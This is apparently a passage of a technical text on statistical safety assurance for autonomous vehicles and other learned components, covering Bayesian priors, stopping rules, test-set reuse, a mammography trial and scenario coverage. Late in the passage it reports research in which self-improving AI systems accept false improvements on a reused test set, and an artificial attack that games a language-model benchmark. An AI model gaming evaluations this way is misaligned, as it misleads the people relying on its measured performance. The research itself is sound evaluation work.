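Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question, because it may be too optimistic there. Suppose the car has driven a million miles without a fatality, the prior probability θ that it meets its target is 0.9, and a regulator asks for the expected death rate. The two-point prior gives 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles. But the assessor has not specified how dangerous the car is if it misses the target, so the other 10% could be placed at about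 one death per million miles. That prior gives 3.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times the human rate.

Before the car has driven a mile, 90% confidence that it meets the target is consistent with a 10% chance that it kills somebody in every mile, which makes the worst-case expectation one death every ten miles. Strigini (2025) uses this point to explain why regulators are right to want backup arguments, which support a looser limit in case the main claim is wrong. If the assessor can also show that the car kills at most once per million miles, the worst-case expectation at the start falls to one death every ten million miles. The backup stops helping after about a million miles without a death, because the driving record alone then supports as strong a claim.

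A developer can also limit early risk by starting with a small fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach, called confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, the assessor calculates a worst-case probability of operating without failure for a limited future period, and safe operation raises that probability for the next stage.

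### After a failure

A single death changes the calculation drastically. In the worst prior, θ now sits at the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers possible, because an almost perfect car is the good car least likely to have killed anyone. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10<sup>−15</sup> deaths per mile, since a tyre can fail on a motorway however good the software is. With p<sub>0</sub> for the floor, the mileage for one death becomes

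n ≈ {ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] + ln(p / p<sub>0</sub>)} / p

The requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion for θ = 0.9, and from 476 million to about 2 billion for θ = 0.1. A classical test that allows for one death needs only about 435 million miles.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the floor, which had no effect on the clean run. Setting the floor ten times lower would add another 211 million miles, and if it were zero, no mileage would be enough to support the claim. The assessor can reduce the extra mileage by also stating how likely the rate is to lie just below the target, but then has to justify that probability too.

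Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work showing that, after a repair, it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the past successes, and assume the repair changed nothing, than to restart the count. They applied this to a component that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which gives every failure rate equal weight, the component must be tested on 4,602 demands if none fails, 9,229 if one fails and 46,239 if nine fail.

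Salako and Muhammad then kept only part of the uniform prior. They fixed the total probability it gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000, but left its shape within each range open. Their theorem finds the worst result of Bayesian updating across all priors that fit such a description. The required number of demands rose to 46,861 with no failure, 52,320 with one and 245,460 with nine. The smooth shape of the uniform prior had therefore reduced the required testing by about nine-tenths, though no evidence supported that shape. If the assessor specifies only two ranges, one failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, however many successes follow.

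### A new release or a new city

Zhao and colleagues handle a software update by adding a second number, φ, the confidence that the new release is at least as safe as the old one. The same calculation covers a move to a new city. Suppose again that θ = 0.9 for the old release, which has driven 69 million miles without a death. The table shows how many miles the new release must drive without a death for 95% confidence that it meets the human benchmark.

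| Confidence φ that the new release is no worse | Without the old record | With the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million | none |
| 0.99 | 79 million | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 194 million | about 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At φ = 0.8 the old record helps very little, and extending it hardly changes this, because the requirement never falls below about 160 million miles. An extremely long record even raises the requirement again, because it fits perfectly with the possibility that the old release was almost flawless and the new one is worse and just misses the criterion.

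When φ = 0.8, the assessor needs more than the 69 million miles that would suffice with θ = 0.9 for the new release directly, because they have that confidence only in the old release. Combined with an 80% chance that the new one is no worse, this guarantees only 70% confidence that the new release meets the target.

A retrained network needs its own evidence for φ. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation before each release and a growing library of tests that repeat past situations. They reject a falling rate of disengagements (occasions when a safety driver takes over from the software) as evidence, because drivers sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong, sometimes miss real danger, and may pay less attention as the software improves. A falling rate over past versions also does not show that the latest update continued the trend.

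Operating conditions can change even when the software and the city stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car that is driven in summer and then in winter, when the mix of rain, darkness and glare is different. Reusing the summer record in full risks overconfidence, but discarding it wastes evidence and requires more testing.

### Tests that may not be independent

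Like the rule of three, these formulas treat the trials as independent, but Salako and Zhao's model lets the assessor doubt this. It adds a number λ, the probability that the component fails a test after failing the one before. If λ equals the overall failure rate x, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. At λ = 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so the probability of passing them all is 1 − x however many there are, and a million passes provide no more evidence than one.

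Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, derive the worst-case prior for an assessor who doubts that test results are independent. Suppose a component is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and the assessor is 75% confident before testing that it fails at most once in 100,000. The assessor also gives a 5% probability that test results cluster. The worst-case probability that the component meets its criterion rises to about 90% after 35,000 tests without failure, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 9% after 500,000.

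More success in testing can reduce confidence. A component that only just met the target would fail about five times in 500,000 demands. If no failures appear in that many, the assessor has to consider whether the tests are too easy or the software that checks the results is missing failures. More tests of the same kind cannot settle this, so the assessor has to examine how the team generates and scores the tests.

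Even a tiny doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion drawn from them. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a component passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the component fails no more than about once in 21,000 demands. With a 0.35% prior probability that the results are clustered, the limit at the same confidence is one failure in ten demands.

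The penalty is smaller if the component might have no faults. For a simple reactor protection system with a 70% chance of being fault-free, and the same 5% doubt, confidence rises towards a limit of 93% as tests without failures accumulate. Nobody can expect a driving network to be fault-free, but an occasional isolated failure can help, because it shows that the tests don't all give the same result as the first. Confidence can then approach certainty, though only after a much longer test.

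### Performance that depends on conditions

Bad weather is an obvious cause of clustered failures, and engineers can partly account for it by keeping separate records for different conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, make a Bayesian estimate for each combination of conditions. They tested an object detector on road images from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection and counted each visible person as one trial.

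| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The combined figure is badly wrong for fog, although it looks very precise because it uses almost 25,000 people. The 25% is also uncertain, because only 22 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk and several may share an image. It is still enough reason to keep the detector out of those conditions until someone has tested it there.

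Separate estimates also make it easier to predict performance in a new city, because an engineer can reweight them to match local conditions. If a tenth of pedestrians there appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the detector would find about 61% of all pedestrians. This works only if the categories capture whatever affects the detector and the car identifies its conditions correctly. When Herd and colleagues filed some of the clear-daylight results under fog, the estimate for fog rose misleadingly.

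CUBICS uses a prior equivalent to two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, rather than a worst-case prior. The test data contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The estimated detection rate for such trucks was still 33%, all of which comes from the imaginary success. Herd and colleagues give the estimate a high uncertainty score and treat it as a reason for more testing, which is sensible, but nobody should use the 33% itself in a safety claim.

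### Where θ can come from

The arithmetic of conservative Bayesian inference is sound, but a learned component offers few good grounds for a high prior confidence θ. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) base this confidence on the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. For driverless cars, this again requires too much driving. Confirming that even one earlier system met a target of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles would take more than 27 billion miles without a death.

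Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, look for evidence in the network itself. They divide its possible inputs into small regions, estimate how often it misclassifies inputs in each region, and weight the results by the operational profile. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. It can support a prior for errors per input if the profile is accurate and all the inputs in a region belong to the same class. Converting errors per input into deaths per mile requires evidence about the rest of the car.

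The most promising source of earlier evidence may be a part of the car that does not learn. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Much of θ would then depend on that system. Its reliability still depends on the situations the network gets the car into, which retraining can change. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding support for strong enough prior beliefs needs further research.

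Somebody also has to check θ, because where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the company that wants to launch could choose the value itself, either from test data or by questioning its own experts. A reviewer can ask for the required mileage at several values of θ, since lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 quadruples the mileage. The reviewer should also check that the company has not counted the same simulation results both in θ and as test miles.

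Later experience can show that a prior was wrong. If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at a hundredth of the human rate, they would be expected to have about 0.06 in their first 271 million miles. They had at least two, which would happen by chance only about once in 600 times at that rate. Other road users started both crashes, so the cars might still meet a target that covered only crashes they caused. But suppose an assessor had been 90% confident that the cars would meet the hundredfold target with every fatal crash counted. The formula would then have cut the required mileage by three-quarters because of a belief that was almost certainly false.

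## Fixing the stopping rule before testing starts

The rule of three limits the chance that a bad component passes, but only if the team fixed the length of the test before seeing any results. A team that has a failure late in an expensive test will be tempted to keep testing and see whether the results improve, but every extra chance to pass makes it more likely that a bad component will. Writing the stopping rule in advance removes this temptation, and a well-designed rule still lets the team finish early when the evidence is strong. Some teams instead stop when testing no longer turns up new kinds of situation, a rule that the next section covers.

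### How extending a test weakens it

Suppose a component may fail in at most a fraction p of its trials. The team plans 3.00/p trials and will accept the component if it never fails. After one failure, the team extends the test to 4.74/p trials in total and accepts the component if it doesn't fail again. After a second failure, the team extends the test to 6.30/p trials in total and accepts the component if there is no third. Each of these three plans is a valid 95% test on its own.

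The three plans are weaker when used in sequence. A component exactly at the limit has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first stage. It has a further 2.6% chance of failing once in the first 3.00/p trials and then not at all in the next 1.74/p, which brings its total chance of passing to 7.6%. The third stage adds 1.8%, for a total of 9.4%, nearly double the 5% that the team would probably report. If the team kept extending the test in this way, the component would eventually pass by chance.

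A team can check the results every day and keep its 5% error rate, provided that the first failure ends the test. The error rate rises when the team gives the component another way to pass.

Bayesian calculations avoid this problem in one sense, because for a given prior, one failure in 4.74/p trials gives the same posterior whether or not the team had planned to extend the test. But that posterior is only as sound as the prior, so a regulator who distrusts the company's prior will still want to know how often the procedure passes bad components.

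### Planned interim looks

Medical researchers often need to look at results before a trial ends, in case the treatment is harming people. A group-sequential design allows this by fixing the number of looks in advance and dividing the permitted error among them. Lan and DeMets published the best-known way of dividing it, alpha spending, in 1983.

In the example above, the team could allocate a third of its 5% to each of three looks. The component would then pass after 4.09/p trials with no failures, after 5.50/p with at most one, or after 6.74/p with at most two. A component at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing overall. One that fails at a tenth of the limit would have a 97% chance of passing overall and about a two-in-three chance of passing at the first look. The original 3.00/p test with no extensions would pass that component only 74% of the time.

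### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a look after every trial. His sequential probability ratio test compares two failure rates: p<sub>1</sub>, the limit set by the acceptance criterion, and p<sub>0</sub>, a lower rate that the developer hopes to have achieved. After n miles and k failures, the record is more probable at p<sub>0</sub> than at p<sub>1</sub> by a factor of

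(p<sub>0</sub> / p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>k</sup> × e<sup>(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)n</sup>

For error rates of 5% in each direction, the team accepts the component when this ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Testing continues while the ratio is between those values.

Take RAND's benchmark of 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup> deaths per mile as p<sub>1</sub> and a tenth of it as p<sub>0</sub>. Taking logarithms, the team accepts the car when

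n ≥ (ln 19 + k ln 10) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)

Acceptance requires about 300 million miles if there are no deaths, plus 235 million for each death. The rejection boundary is 235 million miles times the number of deaths, minus 300 million. One death can therefore never lead to rejection, but two within the first 169 million miles would. The table compares the miles needed for acceptance under the three procedures.

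| Deaths so far | Extending after each failure | Three planned looks | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 376 million | 300 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 505 million | 535 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 619 million | 770 million |
| Chance that a car exactly at the limit passes | 9.4% | 5% | about 5% |

Wald's test is strict after a failure, but a good car seldom has a failure during the test. A car with a tenth of the permitted death rate would finish in fewer than 400 million miles on average. A fixed-length test that gave the same car a similar chance of passing would take 578 million miles.

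Checking the ratio constantly is safe here because, for a car exactly at the limit, the ratio rises and falls but its average over many tests stays at one. If more than one test in 19 reached a ratio of 19, the average would be above one.

The developer has to guess p<sub>0</sub>, and a bad guess makes the test longer or fails more acceptable cars. For instance, a car with about 40% of the permitted death rate has roughly even odds of passing this version of the test. But a bad guess does not make it easier for a dangerous car to pass, whereas an inflated prior confidence θ reduces the evidence required.

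Waymo's record shows why the stopping rule has to be fixed before testing starts. At the human rate of 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles, the same test would accept a fleet with two involvements after about 381 million miles. Waymo had driven 271 million by June 2026. Someone who wanted a quicker answer could now choose a different p<sub>0</sub> or benchmark, knowing what result each would produce, and the 5% error rate would then mean very little.

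### Estimates that stay valid whenever testing stops

An engineer may want a running estimate of the failure rate rather than a verdict. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only at a sample size chosen in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. The engineer can stop at any point, for any reason, and use the latest interval.

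Wald's ratio provides a simple one. With p<sub>0</sub> set at a tenth of each limit under test, and a threshold of 20 in place of 19, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials and k failures is about

(3.3 + 2.6k) / n

Suppose a pedestrian detector has missed four people in 10,000 encounters. If the team had planned exactly 10,000 encounters, the 95% upper limit would be 0.92 misses per 1,000, and the detector would meet a criterion of one in 1,000. The confidence sequence gives an upper limit of 1.36 per 1,000, so the detector needs about 3,600 more encounters without a miss to meet the criterion. More complex formulas narrow the gap between the two limits by averaging over many values of p<sub>0</sub>.

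Robotics researchers have taken up these methods because somebody has to reset the scene by hand after each trial. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared pairs of robot controllers. In simulations, a conventional significance test repeated after every trial exceeded its permitted error rate, while three sequential tests stayed within theirs. They also analysed 50 real trials of two controllers that fold a towel, which succeeded 56% and 92% of the time. The sequential tests needed 17 to 23 trials of each controller to detect the difference. In a harder comparison, between success rates of 59% and 68%, none of them found a significant difference after 100 trials.

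Two of the three tests, including Snyder and colleagues' own, require the team to fix a maximum number of trials beforehand. The third is valid for any number of trials, but it was less likely to detect small differences within 500 trials. A team with a firm budget therefore gives up some power if it chooses the third test.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to more detailed scores and reports savings of 25% to 35% in simulated trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends it to larger groups of controllers, ranking them with up to half as many physical trials as earlier rigorous methods. The team can use simulation results to decide how to divide the permitted error among the comparisons, but must fix that division before the first trial. As with Wald's p<sub>0</sub>, a misleading simulation wastes trials but doesn't raise the error rate.

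### Restarting the count after a repair

These procedures also assume that the component stays the same, so strictly speaking, the count restarts from zero whenever developers retrain it. Restarting is less cautious than it sounds, because it erases any earlier failures along with the successes.

Suppose a car in Wald's test kills somebody after 50 million miles and the developer retrains the network. If the old record still counts, the car needs 535 million miles in total, or 485 million more. If the count restarts, it needs 300 million more. Restarting is stricter only if the death comes after more than 235 million miles.

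Since the retraining may have changed nothing that mattered or made the car worse, a cautious stopping rule would require the larger figure. The new version must drive 300 million miles of its own, and the combined record, including the death, must also pass.

Restarting also allows unlimited attempts. Suppose every retrained version has a failure rate exactly at the limit, p, and the team gives each one a fresh rule-of-three test, abandoning it at the first failure. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 40%. On average, the team would need 20 versions and about 19/p trials in total to get a pass. For a detector allowed one miss in 1,000, that is only 19,000 encounters, which a company could run in simulation within days.

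The team can prevent this by spreading the 5% over all the versions it might ever test. For example, it can give version j a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), since these shares never add up to more than one. The first version then has a 2.5% error allowance and needs 3.7/p clean trials, the second needs 4.8/p and the tenth 7.7/p. This is practical when trials take few resources. The team also needs to keep an honest count of the versions it has tried, including those it abandoned early.

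### Using one test set many times

A file of labelled images is much easier to reuse than a stretch of road. Developers can run every new version of a detector on it, and after enough versions the scores become too high. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with 50 candidate models whose true accuracy is about 86%. On a test set of 200 cases, chance moves each score by about 2.5 points, so the best of the 50 is likely to score five or six points too high. The winner scores 92.0% on the shared test set and 86.0% on a second, unused set.

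Besides picking the luckiest model, developers use each test result to design the next model, so later models depend on the particular images in the test set. A correction for the number of models tested does not account for this, because it assumes that the developers chose the models without any knowledge of the test data.

An early practical answer came from *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019), which describes software that calculates how large a test set must be and sends an alarm when it is worn out. To measure accuracy to within a margin ε, with a chance δ of error, it requires

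n = ln(m / δ) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>)

examples, where m is the number of situations in which the estimate might go wrong. The table uses a margin of one percentage point and a one-in-10,000 chance of error.

| Use of the test set | m | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 46,000 |
| 32 models, with results hidden from the developers | 32 | 63,000 |
| Up to 32 models, with a new test set after the first pass | 32 | 63,000 |
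| 32 models, with the developers told pass or fail each time | 2<sup>32</sup> | 157,000 |

In the last row, the developers' next model can depend on every earlier pass or fail, and 32 such results can form 2<sup>32</sup> different sequences. The formula accounts for all of them, but this takes fewer extra examples than the number of sequences suggests because m appears inside a logarithm. Using a separate test set for each model would take about two million examples. In the third row, the developers see only failures while the set is in use, so there is only one possible history at each step.

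The method assumes that developers learn only whether the model passed or failed. If they also see the score or the images that the model got wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. This seriously restricts a safety team, which needs to study each failure, so in practice the team needs one set of images to learn from and another that it keeps locked.

Recent successors are designed for AI systems that propose and test changes to themselves, which use up a test set far faster than people do. The method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also reveals only which change, if any, the test accepted. It tightens the error bound by taking account of how rarely changes succeed. If two of the first 32 proposals passed, there are 496 possible histories, compared with more than four billion if any number might have passed. *TAME* (2026) limits the number of histories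 by replacing the test set after a fixed number of acceptances. Under its formula, replacing the set after two acceptances would reduce the 157,000 examples in the table to about 102,000.

Sun and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a program that predicts types of forest cover, over 200 rounds, and tested the changes on the same 2,000 examples throughout. Across 30 runs, accepting the best-scoring change led to about 390 changes, of which 75 were false improvements. Their own method made about 96 changes, none of them false. Both methods ended with almost the same real gain, about seven percentage points, so the false improvements did little damage to average accuracy in that experiment. But a team using the first method to sign off each version separately would have been wrong roughly one time in five.

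Results on large public benchmarks have also been more reliable than the theory would suggest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) summarises studies that built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, but mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones. Models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. That is reassuring for researchers who want to rank models, but an engineer has to compare accuracy with a fixed limit, so a loss of ten points would matter whatever caused it.

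Safety testing may also be more exposed than those benchmarks because it uses several criteria. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that each additional criterion gives developers another way to set a record and so to learn about the hidden data. They built an artificial attack that submits to a language-model benchmark up to 32,768 times. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it produced a false winner in 0.8% of attempts. When it saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, it produced a false winner in 99% of attempts. On three other benchmarks, the attack often worked even with overall scores alone. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development, with no intent to cheat, has this problem.

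### A stopping rule in practice: the Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a learned component under rules the team had fixed beforehand. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the trial, a neural network scored each image from 1 to 10. Images that scored 10 went to two readers, and the rest went to one. All the readers could see the score, and the network marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

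*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial whose main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which screening may have missed. The AI-supported method would count as "non-inferior" if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The researchers calculated that following 100,000 women for two years would give at least an 80% chance of showing this.

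The researchers also planned one safety check, after 80,000 women had joined. The existing programme detected about five cancers per 1,000 women, and they could halt the trial if the AI group's rate was down to three. It was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. The check could stop the trial for harm but could not end it early with a success on the main outcome, so it did not make a false success more likely. It came rather late, however, because about 40,000 women would already have been screened with the network if it had been causing cancers to be missed. The only earlier warning would have come from the clinic's routine monitoring of how many women it called back for further tests.

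The difference in detection at the interim check just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The larger sample was part of the original plan. Extending the trial until the difference became significant would have been the fault described at the start of this section. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 among all the women, a clear difference (p = 0.0021).

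In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result, from almost 106,000 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed because the whole interval lies below 1.20.

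The trial passed narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If both groups had had 93, the upper limit would have been about 1.33, which is above the trial's margin. The AI group therefore needed somewhat fewer interval cancers than the control group just to qualify as not much worse. This problem is common when outcomes are rare, even in a trial of this size.

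The trial showed that this screening programme could cut its reading workload by 44% without a large rise in interval cancers. It did not show that AI reduces them, since the data are consistent with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, but some of the additional cancers might never have caused illness. Sánchez notes that the trial was not designed to measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer. All the images came from one make of scanner. The same 16 radiologists read them, and most were experienced, so a clinic with less experienced staff might get different results.

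The result also applies only to one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did not give that score to any more of the interval cancers. Version 2.1 would probably do at least as well in the clinic, but the trial's confidence interval does not apply to it. The first women joined in April 2021, nearly five years before the main result, so a similar trial of each new version would probably finish after its replacement was on sale. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on them. Those runs can show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

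## Measuring how many kinds of situation have been tested

A car could drive a million miles on empty motorways without meeting a pedestrian, so a team that counts only miles or trials could finish its test without testing the car where it is most likely to hurt somebody. Engineers therefore also measure coverage, the share of relevant situations that the tests have included. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe coverage as a practical way to choose test inputs and decide when to stop testing, given that the number of possible inputs is effectively infinite.

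### Scenario types and their instances

A scenario type is a class of situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. Each type has parameters, which for a cut-in include the gap and the two vehicles' speeds. Giving every parameter a value produces a concrete instance that a simulator can run, such as a van at 80 km/h cutting in 15 metres ahead of a car at 100 km/h.

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) splits the decision to stop testing into two questions. The first is whether the team has tested every scenario type that occurs in real traffic, and the second is whether it has tested enough instances of each type. Records of real traffic can help to answer the first question, whichever software the car runs. The second requires tests of the car itself, and a software update can make those tests useless. In the paper's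 example, a test reveals a fault because the car changes lanes into the space between two others and gets too close to one of them. A more cautious version of the software stays in its lane, so the same test no longer includes a lane change.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector missing people in fog. Developers following it sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or narrowing the operating domain, and they search for unknown ones to treat the same way. Before release, they must argue that the remaining risk from both is acceptable. Unknown hazards can arise in a missing scenario type, or in a familiar one at a combination of speed and gap that nobody has tried.

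Nobody can test every instance of a type of situation, because even five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 instances. Hauer and colleagues recommend concentrating on extreme instances, where failures are more likely. A team that does this usually assumes that a car that handles a hard instance will also handle easier ones.

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examined that assumption in eight openly available autopilots, along with a second assumption, that a car which completes a manoeuvre from one position would complete it from every later position along the way. Most of the autopilots did not behave so consistently. A car that copes with a 10-metre gap may therefore still crash with a 15-metre one, so a grid of passed tests is weak evidence about the points in between.

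Li and colleagues also warn against tests that provide little evidence about the system. No car could have stopped for the runner who started 20 metres from SMIRK, so that collision is poor evidence of a fault. Driving through a green light at a steady speed is likewise poor evidence that a car obeys traffic lights, because a car that ignored them would also pass.

### Pairs of conditions

Combinations of conditions such as weather and road surface multiply even faster than parameters. Twenty conditions with four values each have about a trillion combinations. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposes counting pairs of values from different conditions instead. The same twenty conditions have only 3,040 such pairs, and each test image covers 190 of them.

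The example uses weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), road surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and road shape (straight or curved). There are 18 combinations of all three and 21 pairs of values from different categories. The table shows how coverage grows as a team adds images.

| Image added | New pairs | Pairs covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, stone, straight | 3 | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Rainy, tarmac, curved | 3 | 6 of 21 (29%) |
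| Cloudy, mud, curved | 3 | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Sunny, tarmac, curved | 2 | 11 of 21 (52%) |

The fourth image adds only two pairs because the second image already showed a curved tarmac road. Nine well-chosen images can cover all 21 pairs, but they leave half of the 18 full combinations untested, and the detector might fail on one of those.

A pair also counts as covered after a single image, even if the detector got that image wrong, as it did with Herd and colleagues' only image of a truck in fog at night. Pairwise coverage helps a team find categories with no images with little effort, but the team needs many more images to estimate performance in each category.

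### Tags on recorded traffic

Weather and road surface do not describe what other vehicles are doing. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, measured coverage of traffic situations in highD, a collection of drone videos from six stretches of German motorway. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the car under test. Software found more than 200,000 examples of ten scenario types. The counts ranged from 102,308 for following a vehicle at steady speed to 819 for merging into an occupied lane. The software also tagged details such as a nearby truck or a vehicle alongside.

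With 18 tags and ten types, there are 180 combinations. If N is the number of examples of a combination, and the team wants at least n of each, then

coverage = (sum of min(n, N) over all combinations) / (n × number of combinations)

The recordings score 100% for n = 10. For n = 100 they score about 97%, because nine combinations have fewer than 100 examples. The rarest, in which the car changes lanes ahead of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moves to the right, has 12. Because the score is an average, losing all 12 would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so an engineer should check the combinations with the fewest examples as well as the total.

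de Gelder and colleagues also checked whether their ten types described everything in the recordings. At about a quarter of all moments, none of the types applied. Adding a type for having no vehicle ahead would close that gap. But they point out that very broad types, such as "driving on motorway", would also achieve 100%. This check can therefore reveal a missing type, but it cannot establish that the types are detailed enough.

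The tags should come from the operating domain, but the 18 in this experiment do not cover weather or light. The score would be the same if every recording came from a sunny afternoon, so it could not support sign-off for driving in rain. Tags also record that a vehicle cut in, but not how closely. De Gelder and colleagues recommend combining tags with a measure of how much of each parameter's range the recordings cover, though this is practical only for a few parameters.

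### How long it takes to see every type

A coverage percentage requires a known total, and nobody knows how many scenario types real traffic contains. Hauer and colleagues treat this as a coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys random packets until they have every card in a set. Each recorded scenario is a packet, and its type is the card inside.

If a type makes up a share p of all scenarios, the rule of three gives about 3/p independent draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 30,000 for p = 10<sup>−4</sup>. If there are k such types, the chance of seeing them all in n draws is about

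(1 − e<sup>−pn</sup>)<sup>k</sup>

It takes about 76,000 draws to see every one of 100 such types, and about 99,000 to see every one of 1,000. The number of draws needed therefore depends much more on how rare the types are than on how many there are.

Hauer and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule by adding one hypothetical type to the known ones. The team chooses how rare the hypothetical type is, and a simulation draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared. If the team has recorded more scenarios than the simulation needed without finding a new type, it can stop collecting. The table gives the number of scenarios required for a 95% chance that every type has appeared.

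| Catalogue | Known types | New type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, small | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Highway, large | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, small | 6 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, large | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

By the rule of three, every figure in the last column should be about 300,000, so the higher highway figures are probably simulation errors.

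Only the small city catalogue is based on real driving data, which the US Department of Transportation collected. The researchers who built the catalogue defined its six types by hand and assigned every recording to one of them, so it could not have revealed a seventh type. Hauer and colleagues invented the other three catalogues to see how the method behaves.

The large highway catalogue represents 50,000 recorded scenarios. At 99% confidence, the rule requires 46,561 scenarios for a new type that occurs once in 10,000, so the team could stop. For a type that occurs once in 100,000, it requires 512,982, so the team would have to keep recording. Whether the catalogue counts as complete depends on how rare a type the team is willing to ignore, which Hauer and colleagues acknowledge is hard to choose in advance.

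The rule is also stricter than it needs to be. In the large city catalogue, some known types occur only once in 10,000 scenarios. The simulation has to find all the known types again, so the rule requires 46,007 scenarios even when the new type is ten times as common as those rare ones. The team has already seen the known types, so about 3,000 scenarios would be enough to rule out a new type that common.

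### Estimating what nobody has seen

The coupon-collector rule requires a guess about how rare a missing type is. Good–Turing estimation, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which I. J. Good published in 1953, avoids that guess. It estimates the combined probability of all the types that have not yet appeared:

unseen probability ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of draws

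A type with share p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>, the chance that the type is absent from n − 1 draws and appears in the next. Summing over all types gives the chance that the next scenario is of a new type.

Suppose traffic includes 100 rare types, each making up one in 10,000 scenarios, and a team records 30,000 scenarios. On average, about 15 of the rare types will appear exactly once and five will not appear at all. Good–Turing gives 15/30,000, or one in 2,000, which matches the combined probability of the five missing types.

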